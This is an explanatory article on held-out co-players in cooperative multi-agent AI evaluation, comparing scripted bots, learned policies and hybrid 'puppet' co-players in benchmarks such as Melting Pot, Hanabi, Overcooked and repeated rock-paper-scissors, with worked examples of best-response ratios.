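# Scripted bots versus learned policies as held-out co-players in evaluations of cooperative AI

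## What is a held-out co-player, and why test with one?

A held-out co-player is an agent that evaluators keep out of a learning system's training and introduce only for the test. The practice is part of cooperative AI, the study of AI agents that work alongside people and other machines. Most of the evidence about it comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by a numerical reward. The tested agent, also called the focal agent or ego agent, is the one being evaluated. A co-player is any other agent in the same episode, whether a partner, a rival or both, and the test population is the set of co-players that evaluators reserve for testing.

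Machine learning researchers routinely reserve material for testing, such as pictures that an image classifier has never seen. When several agents share a world, each agent is also part of the problem the others have to solve. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets or the majority on the road. The streets and traffic rules are the same in both cases, but the reward for a given way of driving is different.

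A way of driving is what researchers call a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything an agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The agent's return is the total reward it collects. That total depends on what everyone in the episode does, so a policy's return is defined only for particular co-players.

### Self-play and shared habits

Developers commonly train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself or with partners from the same training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot talk each pull one lever, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on one lever, such as the fourth, and score 1 every time. Agents from another run settle on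 a different lever, so a pair with one agent from each run earns nothing. Pulling the fourth lever is a convention, a choice that works only because the partner expects it, when another choice could have worked just as well.

Now suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Two strangers who both reason that this lever stands out can choose it and collect 0.9 for certain, whereas guessing among the other nine yields about 0.11 on average. Self-play leads away from this lever because a pair that has already coordinated can earn 1 by choosing one of the others.

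The same failure occurs in Hanabi, a full-size cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use scarce hints to inform one another. A perfect game scores 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one leading method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, meaning play between agents from separate training runs. In one case, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

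One method can even score higher than another in self-play but do worse with unfamiliar partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports three-player results in which agents trained with other-play, Hu and colleagues' own remedy, scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. Other-play shuffles interchangeable labels, such as the card colours, during training so that agents cannot build habits on them. Agents from the first level of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play.

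Cross-play between runs of a single method is also a lenient check, because the agents share a training method and a network design, and therefore many habits. Hu and colleagues had twenty members of a board game club play with two bots, one trained by self-play and the other by other-play. The self-play bot had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, while the other-play bot averaged 15.75. Twenty players is a small sample, and Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary, but the self-play bot's drop from 20.99 to 9.15 is large.

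In a zero-shot test, agents can't build such habits together, because they meet without practice games or prior agreement and their policies stay fixed during the test. An agent with a fixed policy can't retrain, but it can still react within the episode because the policy takes the history of play as its input. For example, it may notice that its partner always pulls the ninth lever and start pulling that lever too. Researchers differ on what the agent may assume about its partner. Hu and colleagues assume that the partner's designers also prepared it to play with strangers, while other tests don't make this assumption.

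Large language models come to a game with conventions that nobody taught them for it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests several models on a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Nothing in the game fixes what the light means, so strangers do best to remove the wall and take a certain 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", which worked when it played with itself. In one recorded episode, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Newer models showed no clear trend. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had, while Claude Opus 5 and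 Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

Other evidence suggests that language models can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, found that when two models played Hanabi together, their score reliably fell between the scores each achieved with copies of itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes language model agents as more robust in cross-play than reinforcement learners. However, the best models in the Hanabi study scored only about 15 out of 25, so they may have had few private conventions that a new partner would fail to understand. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of one model tend to choose the same action, which raises their payoff when the players must match and lowers it when they must differ. A self-play score can therefore overstate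 or understate how well a model cooperates with other partners.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, turns the zero-shot test into a standard procedure. It divides an environment into a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical part, made up of the map, the objects and the rules by which they move. The background population is Melting Pot's name for the test population, which supplies the co-players. A substrate plus a background population makes a scenario. Developers may train in the substrate as much as they like but never have access to the background population, so if the score falls between training and test, the likely cause is the unfamiliar co-players, not the map. *Melting Pot* (2021) calls this change in co-players social-environment variation and notes that researchers had studied it much less than changes in the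 physical surroundings. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added support for games in which players have different roles.

The tested agents outnumber the co-players in resident-mode scenarios and are the minority in visitor mode, though some 2021 scenarios split the seats evenly. In the seven-player substrate Clean Up, the tested agents' best behavior can depend on the mode. Apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. In one visitor scenario, three tested agents join four co-players that do almost nothing but clean, so the tested agents do best by eating. In one resident scenario, four tested agents join three co-players that only eat, so at least one of the four has to clean the river.

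The score is the average return of the tested agents, which Melting Pot calls the focal per-capita return:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) · Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ(π | M)]

Here M is a substrate with N seats, c is a list that marks each seat with 1 for a tested agent or 0 for a co-player, and m is the number of ones. The population under test, f, and the background population, g, are probability distributions over policies. For each seat i, the evaluator draws a policy from f if cᵢ is 1 and from g if it is 0, and π is the resulting line-up. Rᵢ is the expected total reward of the player in seat i. To compute the score, the evaluator draws the players, lets them play, adds up the tested agents' rewards, divides by m, and averages the result over many draws.

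Each seat is drawn independently, so a group of tested agents cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. Melting Pot checks for this in its universalization mode, which has no co-players and fills every seat with copies of one policy. In a chemistry game that depends on running two reactions at once, agents trained with the algorithm OPRE scored 237.9 in self-play and 1.5 in universalization. Some of them had specialised and needed the others to do the rest of the work.

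The focal return leaves out the co-players' earnings, so a benchmark of cooperation can reward an agent for exploiting others. In one scenario, a single tested agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with seven co-players that always cooperate, and it scores highly by exploiting them. An evaluator who also wants to know how the co-players fare has to look at their return, which Leibo and colleagues propose as a secondary measure.

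The score is also an average over g, which the evaluation's designers choose, and their choice can change which agent scores higher. In the substrate Bach or Stravinsky, two players earn points only if they pick the same composer, with 3 points for the player who prefers that composer and 2 for the other. With co-players that always chose Bach, agents trained with the algorithm A3C earned 8.3 and agents trained with another algorithm, V-MPO, earned 1.9. With co-players that always chose Stravinsky, they earned 1.7 and 2.3 respectively. If g weights the two kinds of co-player equally, A3C leads by 5.0 to 2.1, but V-MPO leads once Stravinsky players make up more than about nine-tenths of the population. The formula doesn't guarantee that g resembles the partners an agent will meet in use, or covers the range of them.

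### What the first Melting Pot results showed

The best-known finding of the 2021 paper concerns agents trained on shared reward. Leibo and colleagues ran A3C, V-MPO and OPRE in an ordinary version, in which each agent received its own reward, and a "prosocial" version, in which all players shared the reward. In Stag Hunt, one of the games, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter earns 2 whatever the other does. The table gives the mean returns of the OPRE agents, a random agent, and an "exploiter" trained directly in the test scenario as a rough guide to how much a player could earn there.

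| Co-players in Stag Hunt | OPRE, own reward | OPRE, shared reward | Random agent | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training companions (self-play) | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 | – |
| Seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| Seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| Six stag hunters that switch to hare for good once a partner plays hare | 40.4 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 53.8 |

The shared-reward agents had the best self-play score, but they scored lower than the ordinary version in every test and fell almost to the level of random play among hare hunters. The results were similar in Bach or Stravinsky. Shared-reward OPRE earned 10.6 in self-play, about the same as the ordinary version's 10.4, but only 1.6 among Bach players, where the ordinary version earned 8.9 and random play earned 0.1. Leibo and colleagues attribute the shared-reward agents' low test scores to their having learned only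 to cooperate, which made them "exploitable by defectors at test time".

That explanation fits the hare hunters but little else. Nobody defects in a group of seven stag hunters, yet the shared-reward agent still earned less than half as much as the ordinary one. The Bach players didn't defect either, and the tested agent only had to follow them. The paper also describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that receives reward for other players' work may never learn to do its own part. This could explain poor returns even with cooperative co-players, though the experiments did not separate the two causes. Sharing reward helped in Clean Up, where only the shared-reward versions learned to play significantly better than random. With V-MPO, the shared-reward version earned 28.4 in the scenario with three free riders, while the ordinary version earned nothing.

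These were small networks trained from scratch with the algorithms of the time, so the figures don't show how present systems behave. They remain useful as an example in which the same agents ranked in opposite orders when tested in self-play and with held-out co-players.

### Best response and the best-response ratio

Raw returns are also hard to compare across co-players, because they mix how well the agent played with how much there was to win. In the Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, an A3C agent earned similar returns among seven unconditional cooperators (30.9) and among seven players that cooperate until the first defection and never again afterwards (32.9). The exploiter earned 55.7 in the first group and 36.8 in the second, so the agent's return was 55 per cent of the exploiter's among the cooperators and 89 per cent among the unforgiving players. In a third scenario, with two defectors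 among six tested agents, A3C earned only 7.4, but the exploiters earned no more than 7.8.

To separate the two, an evaluator needs the best response, the policy that earns the most possible with a given co-player. If J(π, k) is the return of policy π with co-player k, the best response BR(k) is the policy that maximises J(π, k), and the best-response ratio is

J(π, k) / J(BR(k), k)

A ratio of 1 means that no agent could have done better with that co-player, and 0.5 means that the tested agent earned half of the available return. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its measure, Best Response Proximity, on this ratio. It computes the ratio for each co-player or group of co-players and averages the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme partners do not skew the score. In a simulated football game with three unfamiliar teammates, an agent trained by plain self-play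 scored 0.20, while six methods designed for play with unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81. The ratio also showed that such methods do worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Raw returns can hide this weakness because a skilled partner raises the team's score.

The denominator is unreliable because nobody knows the true best response in a game of any size. Evaluators train an approximation instead, and the training can fail. In one Melting Pot scenario, where four tested agents join twelve aggressive co-players in an orchard, the exploiter trained as that approximation earned 0.0 and V-MPO earned 81.2, so the ratio is undefined. The ratio is also meaningless for negative returns, which are common in competitive games. Melting Pot uses a different scale, which gives 0 to the worst agent in a scenario and 1 to the best. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes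 how Melting Pot's later public contest used the range of the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines instead, so an entry that beat all of them could score above 1. Both scales rate an agent relative to the other agents that were run, so they can't show how far all of those agents fell short of the best response.

These measures all assume a set of co-players, which the evaluator must supply. A co-player can be a scripted bot, whose decision rule a person wrote as code, or a learned policy, whose behaviour came from reinforcement learning or from imitating data. Hybrids use written rules to choose among learned behaviours. The evaluator knows the rule behind each of a scripted bot's moves and can change it, but a bot whose rule is simple enough to write down may not behave like any partner the agent will meet. A learned policy can behave much more like a real partner, but its developers may be unable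 to explain why it acts as it does or predict what it will do with an agent it has never encountered.

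## How are scripted, learned and hybrid co-players built?

Co-players range from scripted bots to learned policies, with many in between, and a single test population may include several kinds. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on teamwork with strangers, supplies hand-written programs, policies trained with reinforcement learning and policies based on records of human play. It covers Hanabi and two other games that researchers often use. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score for each dish they deliver. In Level-Based Foraging, players on a grid collect food, and some items are too heavy for one player.

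### Written rules and planners

The simplest scripted bot is an ordered list of rules. *DuoCook* (2026), a test of visual planning modelled on Overcooked, describes one that fits in a few lines. When the bot is holding something, it takes the first of these actions that the game allows: deliver, wash, plate, fill a bowl or pot, or place the item on a board. When its hands are empty, it looks for a finished dish, then a dirty bowl, then a clean bowl if a pot is ready, and finally ingredients. If two orders compete, it serves the older one. Two copies stay out of each other's way because each prefers different stations and skips any station the other has claimed.

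The bot has an advantage over the models that DuoCook tests because it reads station positions and possible actions directly from the simulator. It still completed only 20.2 per cent of orders on average over 20 maps. A bot with perfect information can play badly if its order of priorities doesn't suit the kitchen. DuoCook does not tune the bot for individual maps, and uses its score to judge how difficult the maps are, not as the most that a player could achieve.

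The scripted teammates in JaxAHT are similarly compact. In Level-Based Foraging, one collects food in a fixed order, another greedily takes the best available item, and another waits for its partner. Some of these rules are so simple that the developers could also script the ideal partner, which plays the exact best response.

A rule list responds to the current state of the game. A state machine adds memory. It is always in one of several modes, and written conditions determine when it switches to another. A player that cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on, needs only two modes. Melting Pot includes co-players that follow this pattern in Chicken, a game in which each player chooses hawk or dove and two hawks get the worst result. These co-players don't track who defected, so after one betrayal, a co-player plays hawk against everyone. This includes others of its kind,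 which then switch too, and soon the whole group is playing hawk. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a tested agent would probably do best by playing dove until near the end of the episode, when no time remains for retaliation.

A planner uses an algorithm to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The designer supplies the goal and a model of how the game responds to each action. In a kitchen game, the goal might be to fill a pot, and the planner would find a route to the onions on any map. The designer knows the bot's goal but has to run the search to find out its next move. The search also needs an assumption about what the partner will do, so two planners with the same goal can behave differently if their assumptions differ.

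### Learned policies

A developer who trains a policy on the game's own reward can still shape it by choosing its training partners. Running with Scissors is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect items before they challenge each other. For one of its scenarios, Leibo and colleagues trained co-players to do well against specialists that each played only rock, only paper or only scissors. The co-players learned to watch which item a partner was collecting and to pick the item that beats it. A tested agent can therefore trick them with a feint. They acquired this weakness in training because their partners never bluffed.

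Developers also vary the random seed, which sets the chance events in a training run, and save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages of training. In a common method called fictitious co-play, the pool contains self-play agents from several seeds, and their early checkpoints serve as less skilled partners. Other methods train a whole pool together and reward it for variety, for example when its partners require different best responses. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, used four methods of this general kind to produce learned teammates for an extended version of Overcooked.

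A designer can go further and replace the game's reward or add to it. In Melting Pot's Capture the Flag, the co-players earned 1 point in training for zapping an opponent, 2 if that opponent was carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. They lost 25 when the other team made a capture. The small rewards guide early training towards the moves that lead to a capture, which produces a more competent player. The same technique can produce a deliberately one-sided player. In the chemistry games, the developers rewarded some co-players for the food from only one of two reactions, so those co-players ignore the other and leave it to the tested agents.

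In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues train partners on the game's own reward plus bonuses or penalties for a few events. A partner may therefore prefer handling plates, for example, but still gains from finishing the dish. Evaluators train many such candidates and select a varied subset. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses twelve such partners selected from 24 candidates in one cooking game, and twelve selected from 60 for each layout in another. Its agent also plays 100 episodes with each of three official Melting Pot co-players for the game Coop Mining: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed type.

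A human proxy is trained on records of people playing, which doesn't guarantee that it plays like a person. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. JaxAHT's Overcooked proxies were trained on a public collection that, by Jing and colleagues' count, holds only about 16 games for each kitchen layout, so the data covers few of the situations a new partner can create. For Level-Based Foraging, JaxAHT's developers recorded 1,299 games by 180 people and used human-regularised reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the game's reward but is penalised for straying too far from human play. For Hanabi, they refer users to proxies that other researchers trained on about 100,000 human games.

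A designer can also prompt a language model to play a character, such as a cook who never leaves the stove. The designer writes the description, but the moves depend on how the model interprets it, which depends on training the designer usually did not control. In the game with the light and the hidden animal, models from different companies interpreted the same signal in opposite ways. Two models with the same character prompt could likewise be quite different partners.

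### How Melting Pot makes its co-players

Leibo and colleagues call every member of the background population a bot, although they use reinforcement learning to produce them all. They make each one in three steps.

In the first step, specification, the designer decides how the bot should behave and looks for a reward that will produce that behaviour. Each substrate reports events as they happen, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and can distinguish them by who was involved and where. The designer can attach a reward to any of these events. This makes the bot's learning problem easier than that of the tested agent, which must learn from pixels and the game's own reward.

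The second step is training, where the main decision is which partners the bot practises with. The bot must still behave as intended when it later meets agents its designer has never seen. Leibo and colleagues therefore include some training partners that are likely to resemble the agents tested later, and most of these partners do not appear in the finished scenario. In Running with Scissors, the rock, paper and scissors specialists trained alongside "free" bots that received the game's own reward. A specialist trained only with other specialists might never have faced a player that reacted to its choices, and its behaviour could have broken down when it met one.

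Finally, the developers test each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, usually a mixture of bots it trained with and bots it has never met. They check that a bot rewarded for a certain event brings that event about, and they reject any bot that fails. This catches bots that never learned their role, but it can easily miss occasional lapses. If a bot drops its role in one episode out of twenty, the developers will see no lapse about 60 per cent of the time if they run ten episodes, and about 21 per cent of the time if they run thirty.

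### The puppet

Some behaviour is hard to produce with a single reward. Rewarding a bot for either cleaning or eating teaches it only that behaviour, but a designer may want a bot that switches between the two depending on what the other players are doing. In Melting Pot's hybrid, called a puppet, a neural network learns the basic behaviours and a short Python program selects which one to use.

Each basic behaviour has a goal tied to a game event. The network receives the current goal as a list g that contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so with two goals, "clean" could be (1, 0) and "eat" could be (0, 1). It converts g into a list of learned numbers, e(g), called an embedding. The embedding goes into the part of the network that carries memory from one step to the next, together with what the bot sees. The network then produces several policies and blends them:

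π(a | x) = Σ_z α_z(e) · π_z(a | x), with α(e) = softmax(e)

Here x is the bot's observation, a is a possible action and π_z is the policy numbered z. The softmax function turns the embedding into positive weights α_z that add up to 1. Suppose there are two policies, which fire the cleaning beam with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the goal "clean" gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the bot fires with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Leibo and colleagues let the network learn the weights instead of assigning one policy to each goal, so two goals can use the same policy for something they both need, such as walking around the map.

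During training, the goal changes at random intervals and the network earns reward for following the current one. This trains it to switch tasks mid-episode, as the finished bot must. In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues give each goal its own value function, the network's estimate of the reward still to come. This makes sense because the reward to expect from a given position in the game can depend on the goal.

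When training is over, the designer adds the written layer, a set of instructions of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". For the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others clean, a simplified version looks like this:

```
threshold = 1

at every step:
    cleaners = number of other players who cleaned
               within the last few steps
    if cleaners >= threshold:
        goal = CLEAN
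    else:
        goal = EAT
    action = puppet(observation, goal)
```

The bot needs a count of the other players who are cleaning. *Clean Up*, the documentation for an independent port of the game, lists this count for the current step among each player's observations. Counting over several steps is safer, because a player at the river may not remove dirt at every step and the bot would otherwise keep turning back towards the apples.

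Changing the threshold changes how the bot behaves. In the 2021 release, the ordinary bot cleans if at least one other player does, and a "suspicious" version cleans only if at least two do. Agapiou and colleagues describe thresholds of two and three for the corresponding bots in Melting Pot 2.0. Scores with this type of co-player are therefore not directly comparable between the two releases.

An explicit rule also lets a reader work out some of its effects without running the game. In one 2021 scenario, five tested agents join two suspicious bots. Two of the tested agents must clean before the bots will help, but one of them can then leave, because each bot still sees two others cleaning, the remaining agent and the other bot. The same reasoning reveals an inconsistency in Melting Pot 2.0, where one scenario has two tested agents join five suspicious bots. Agapiou and colleagues write that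 at least three individuals from the tested group must clean at the start, but only two are present, so the bots would never start cleaning if they followed the rule exactly as described.

The co-players in Allelopathic Harvest are learned policies with no scripted layer of this kind. In this game, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. A berry's chance of ripening at each step is proportional to the number of berries of its colour on the map, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an evenly mixed one. The players benefit from agreeing on a colour, but half of them earn 2 points for a red berry and half earn 2 for a green one, with 1 point for any other colour. For a scenario that needed twelve co-players that favour green, Agapiou and colleagues selected agents with a stronger tendency to plant green from a larger set trained with ACB, their new name for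 the A3C baseline. They mention no special reward for planting green.

An evaluator can say when the Clean Up bot will switch to cleaning, but knows only that the green planters planted more green than the other candidates. The selection doesn't reveal what triggers this habit, which might weaken if the tested agents kept replanting the field in red or zapped anyone who planted green. But selection doesn't require the designer to devise a suitable reward or rule, and it can pick out habits that ordinary training produces on its own.

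### How the types compare in practice

Wang and colleagues rate the kinds of partner that researchers use to test cooperation with strangers. In the table below, cost includes both money and implementation work, and extendability means how easily an evaluator can apply the method to a new game. A set of partners counts as diverse if it varies in both style and skill, and as unseen if it differs from the partners that the agents being tested usually train with.

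| Partner type | Reproducible | Cost | Extendability | Diverse | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | No | High | – | Yes | Yes |
| Human proxies | Yes | Medium | Weak | No | Yes |
| Self-play policies | Yes | Low | Strong | No | No |
| Policies trained to adapt to partners | Yes | Low | Moderate | No | No |
| Scripted specialists | Yes | High | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Random agents | Yes | Low | Strong | No | Yes |
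| ZSC-Eval's reward-based partners | Yes | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes |

Wang and colleagues give their own method the best rating in every column of their table. The ratings are mostly judgements, but one is based on an experiment in which they compared two pools of self-play agents with different seeds and found the pools similar. They rate scripted specialists as diverse, but warn in the accompanying discussion that these bots "may not meet diversity requirements" in complex environments. The main argument against scripts is therefore the labour, since a designer has to write the whole behaviour instead of a few rewards. That argument is weaker in a small game such as Level-Based Foraging, where JaxAHT's scripts follow rules that take only a phrase to describe.

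Whether a partner counts as unseen also depends on how developers trained the tested agent. Jing and colleagues make use of this by training agents only with learned teammates and testing them with four families of scripted ones, which differ in how much of the task they can complete alone. If a developer had trained an agent with similar scripts, the same test partners would be much more familiar to it, and self-play policies would be the unusual ones.

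### What the designer fixes and what stays open

The methods differ in which parts of a co-player's behaviour the designer decides directly.

| Co-player | What the designer fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list or state machine | The response to every situation | How the rules interact with other players |
| Planner | The goal, the model of the game and the assumed partner | The route to the goal, which the search finds |
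| Policy trained on the game's reward | The training partners and the length of training | Conventions, habits and weaknesses |
| Policy trained on a designer's reward | Which events pay, and how much | How the policy brings those events about |
| Policy selected for a trait | The trait and the pool of candidates | What triggers the trait, and all other behaviour |
| Human proxy | The records and the method of fitting them | Behaviour in situations missing from the records |
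| Prompted language model | The description of the character | How the model turns the description into moves |
| Puppet | The goals and the rule for switching between them | How the network pursues each goal |

These differences matter most when a co-player needs fixing. If the Clean Up puppet starts cleaning too late, the designer can lower the threshold without changing the network. If it cleans at the right time but keeps getting in the other players' way at the river, the designer has to retrain the network, because no edit to the written rule will make it move aside. The retrained puppet may also eat, walk or respond to a zap differently.

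## What can a scripted bot show, and where does it mislead?

Because a person wrote a scripted bot's rule, an evaluator can often work out how a good player would respond to the bot before running any games. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that a co-player with a fixed policy is part of the environment from the tested agent's perspective. Finding the best response is therefore a single-agent problem. The evaluator usually has to approximate that response by training when the co-player is a learned policy, but a few lines of arithmetic may be enough when it follows a short rule.

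### A worked example: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose they play indefinitely and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A player who earns 3 in every round then has a total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30.

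Tit-for-tat is a bot that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The tested agent is only ever in one of two situations with it: the bot is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. A best response can make the same move each time a situation recurs, which leaves three plans to compare:

- Always cooperate: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30
- Alternate, starting with a defection: 5 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 26.3
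- Always defect: 5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

Always cooperating is therefore an exact best response, and 30 is the true denominator for the best-response ratio. The alternating agent has a fairly high ratio of 0.88 against tit-for-tat. Against a bot that also starts by cooperating but never forgives a defection, the alternating agent gets 5 in the first round, then 0 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects. Its total is about 9.3, and its ratio falls to 0.31. The evaluator knows why the score fell because the two bots differ only in whether they forgive.

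| Tested agent | Tit-for-tat | Never forgives | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 26.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Always defects | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Best response | 30 | 30 | 10 |

An agent that always cooperates earns the maximum with both of these bots. It also does so with any other bot that never defects first and punishes defection enough to make it unprofitable, so adding more such bots would not expose it. A bot that always defects exposes it immediately, because the unconditional cooperator earns 0 out of a possible 10, while an agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 9. The evaluator can then identify the failure as not protecting itself from a partner that keeps defecting, but only if someone thought to include that bot.

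A designer can also give a scripted bot an adjustable parameter. Suppose tit-for-tat overlooks each defection with probability q. The cooperator still earns 30, the alternating agent earns (5 + 2.7q) / 0.19, and the constant defector earns 14 + 36q. Cooperating is the best response until q reaches about 0.26, alternating is best from there to about 0.57, and constant defection is best above that. An evaluator can run the same agent at several values of q to see whether it responds to how forgiving its partner is.

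Hybrid bots keep some of this advantage. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) describes the co-players in Melting Pot's version of rock-paper-scissors. In one scenario it lists, all seven co-players play rock, so paper is the right choice. In another, some of the rock players switch to scissors after two interactions. An agent that does well in the all-rock scenario but keeps choosing paper against players that have switched has failed to detect the change.

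### A population of tournament bots

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger set of scripts. Two players play rock-paper-scissors 1,000 times in a row, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The benchmark measures whether an agent can work out how a co-player behaves and respond to it. Cooperation with strangers also requires this ability, but the benchmark doesn't measure cooperation itself, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

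The 43 bots come from two programming competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Eighteen are "seed" bots, many of them deliberately weak. One always plays rock, one follows the digits of pi, and one plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move. The best reply to that last bot is easy to find, since it always plays paper after its opponent plays rock, and scissors will then win. The competitors' entries are more elaborate. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of its opponent's next move and derives six strategies from each, including ones that allow for the opponent second-guessing it. It then plays whichever strategy has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, extends the same design.

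Lanctot and colleagues used the bots to measure how well skill transfers to unfamiliar co-players. An agent trained and tested with all 43 bots earned about 220 points per match. Agents trained with 33 bots and tested with the other 10 earned 120 to 130 across 50 different splits. These agents had learned something general, but their return was still more than 40 per cent lower. Even the left-out bots may not have been very unfamiliar, since programmers who work separately can arrive at similar ideas. In a separate experiment, a network trained to predict the moves of 30 bots predicted those of held-out bots correctly 55.7 per cent of the time, well above the one in three expected by chance.

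The benchmark reports each player's average return over the whole population and its average loss to the bot that beats it most heavily. The aggregate score is the return minus the loss. A player that moves at random is almost impossible to exploit but gains nothing from weak opponents, so it scores around zero. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) later used the same bots to test newer methods, including one in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each policy as a program and revises the program when it loses.

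| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Network trained with all 43 bots and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter language model | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Best programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
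| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

Two scripts more than twenty years old still lead the table. The network in third place had trained with every bot in the test, so its score isn't a held-out result. The worst losses recorded probably also understate how much a player can lose. When Lanctot and colleagues trained dedicated exploiters against each bot, a bot's heaviest loss within the population was on average about three-quarters of its loss to the exploiters.

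A series of increasingly complex scripts can also show which kinds of pattern a player can detect. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 such bots for rock-paper-scissors. The simpler ones choose their next move from the last move or two and follow their rule 90 per cent of the time, while the others look for patterns in their opponent's play and try to counter them. An earlier study had recorded 411 people playing these bots for 300 rounds each, and the 2026 study gave the same task to language models from Google and OpenAI. The frontier models won more often than people did and could beat more complex bots. Because the evaluators know which patterns each bot uses, they can tell what sort of pattern a player failed to detect, which they could not learn from a win rate against human opponents.

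However, the bots' fixed habits limit what the result means. A player that tracks the pattern can beat all 15, and none of them will change its method after losing a hundred rounds, whereas a person probably would. A language model is trained to continue sequences, which helps it against an opponent that repeats itself. Designers can make a bot less mechanical by adding as much noise as they choose, and the two bots in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) follow their main rule only 80 per cent of the time. Noise makes the rule harder to detect, but it doesn't make the bot change the rule when it loses.

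### Unit tests for a cook

In cooperative games, a script can be used to test an agent in a single situation rather than over a whole match. Knott and colleagues did this in Overcooked, borrowing the idea of unit tests from programming, where a small piece of code is run on a chosen input and the result is compared with the right answer. Each of their tests places the agent in a specific kitchen situation with a partner, and the agent passes if it does the obviously sensible thing within a time limit.

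The ten types of test fall into three groups. Five concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter that the agent should deliver. The right action in these tests is roughly the same whoever the partner is. Three depend on what the partner is doing. For example, a partner carrying a soup keeps trying to walk through the spot where the agent is standing, so the agent should move. In the last two, the partner stands still or acts at random. The agent should take over the partner's work, but can only recognise the problem by remembering what the partner has done. Small changes in starting position can alter what a trained network does, so each type has several versions, and Knott and colleagues ran 50 trials to score them.

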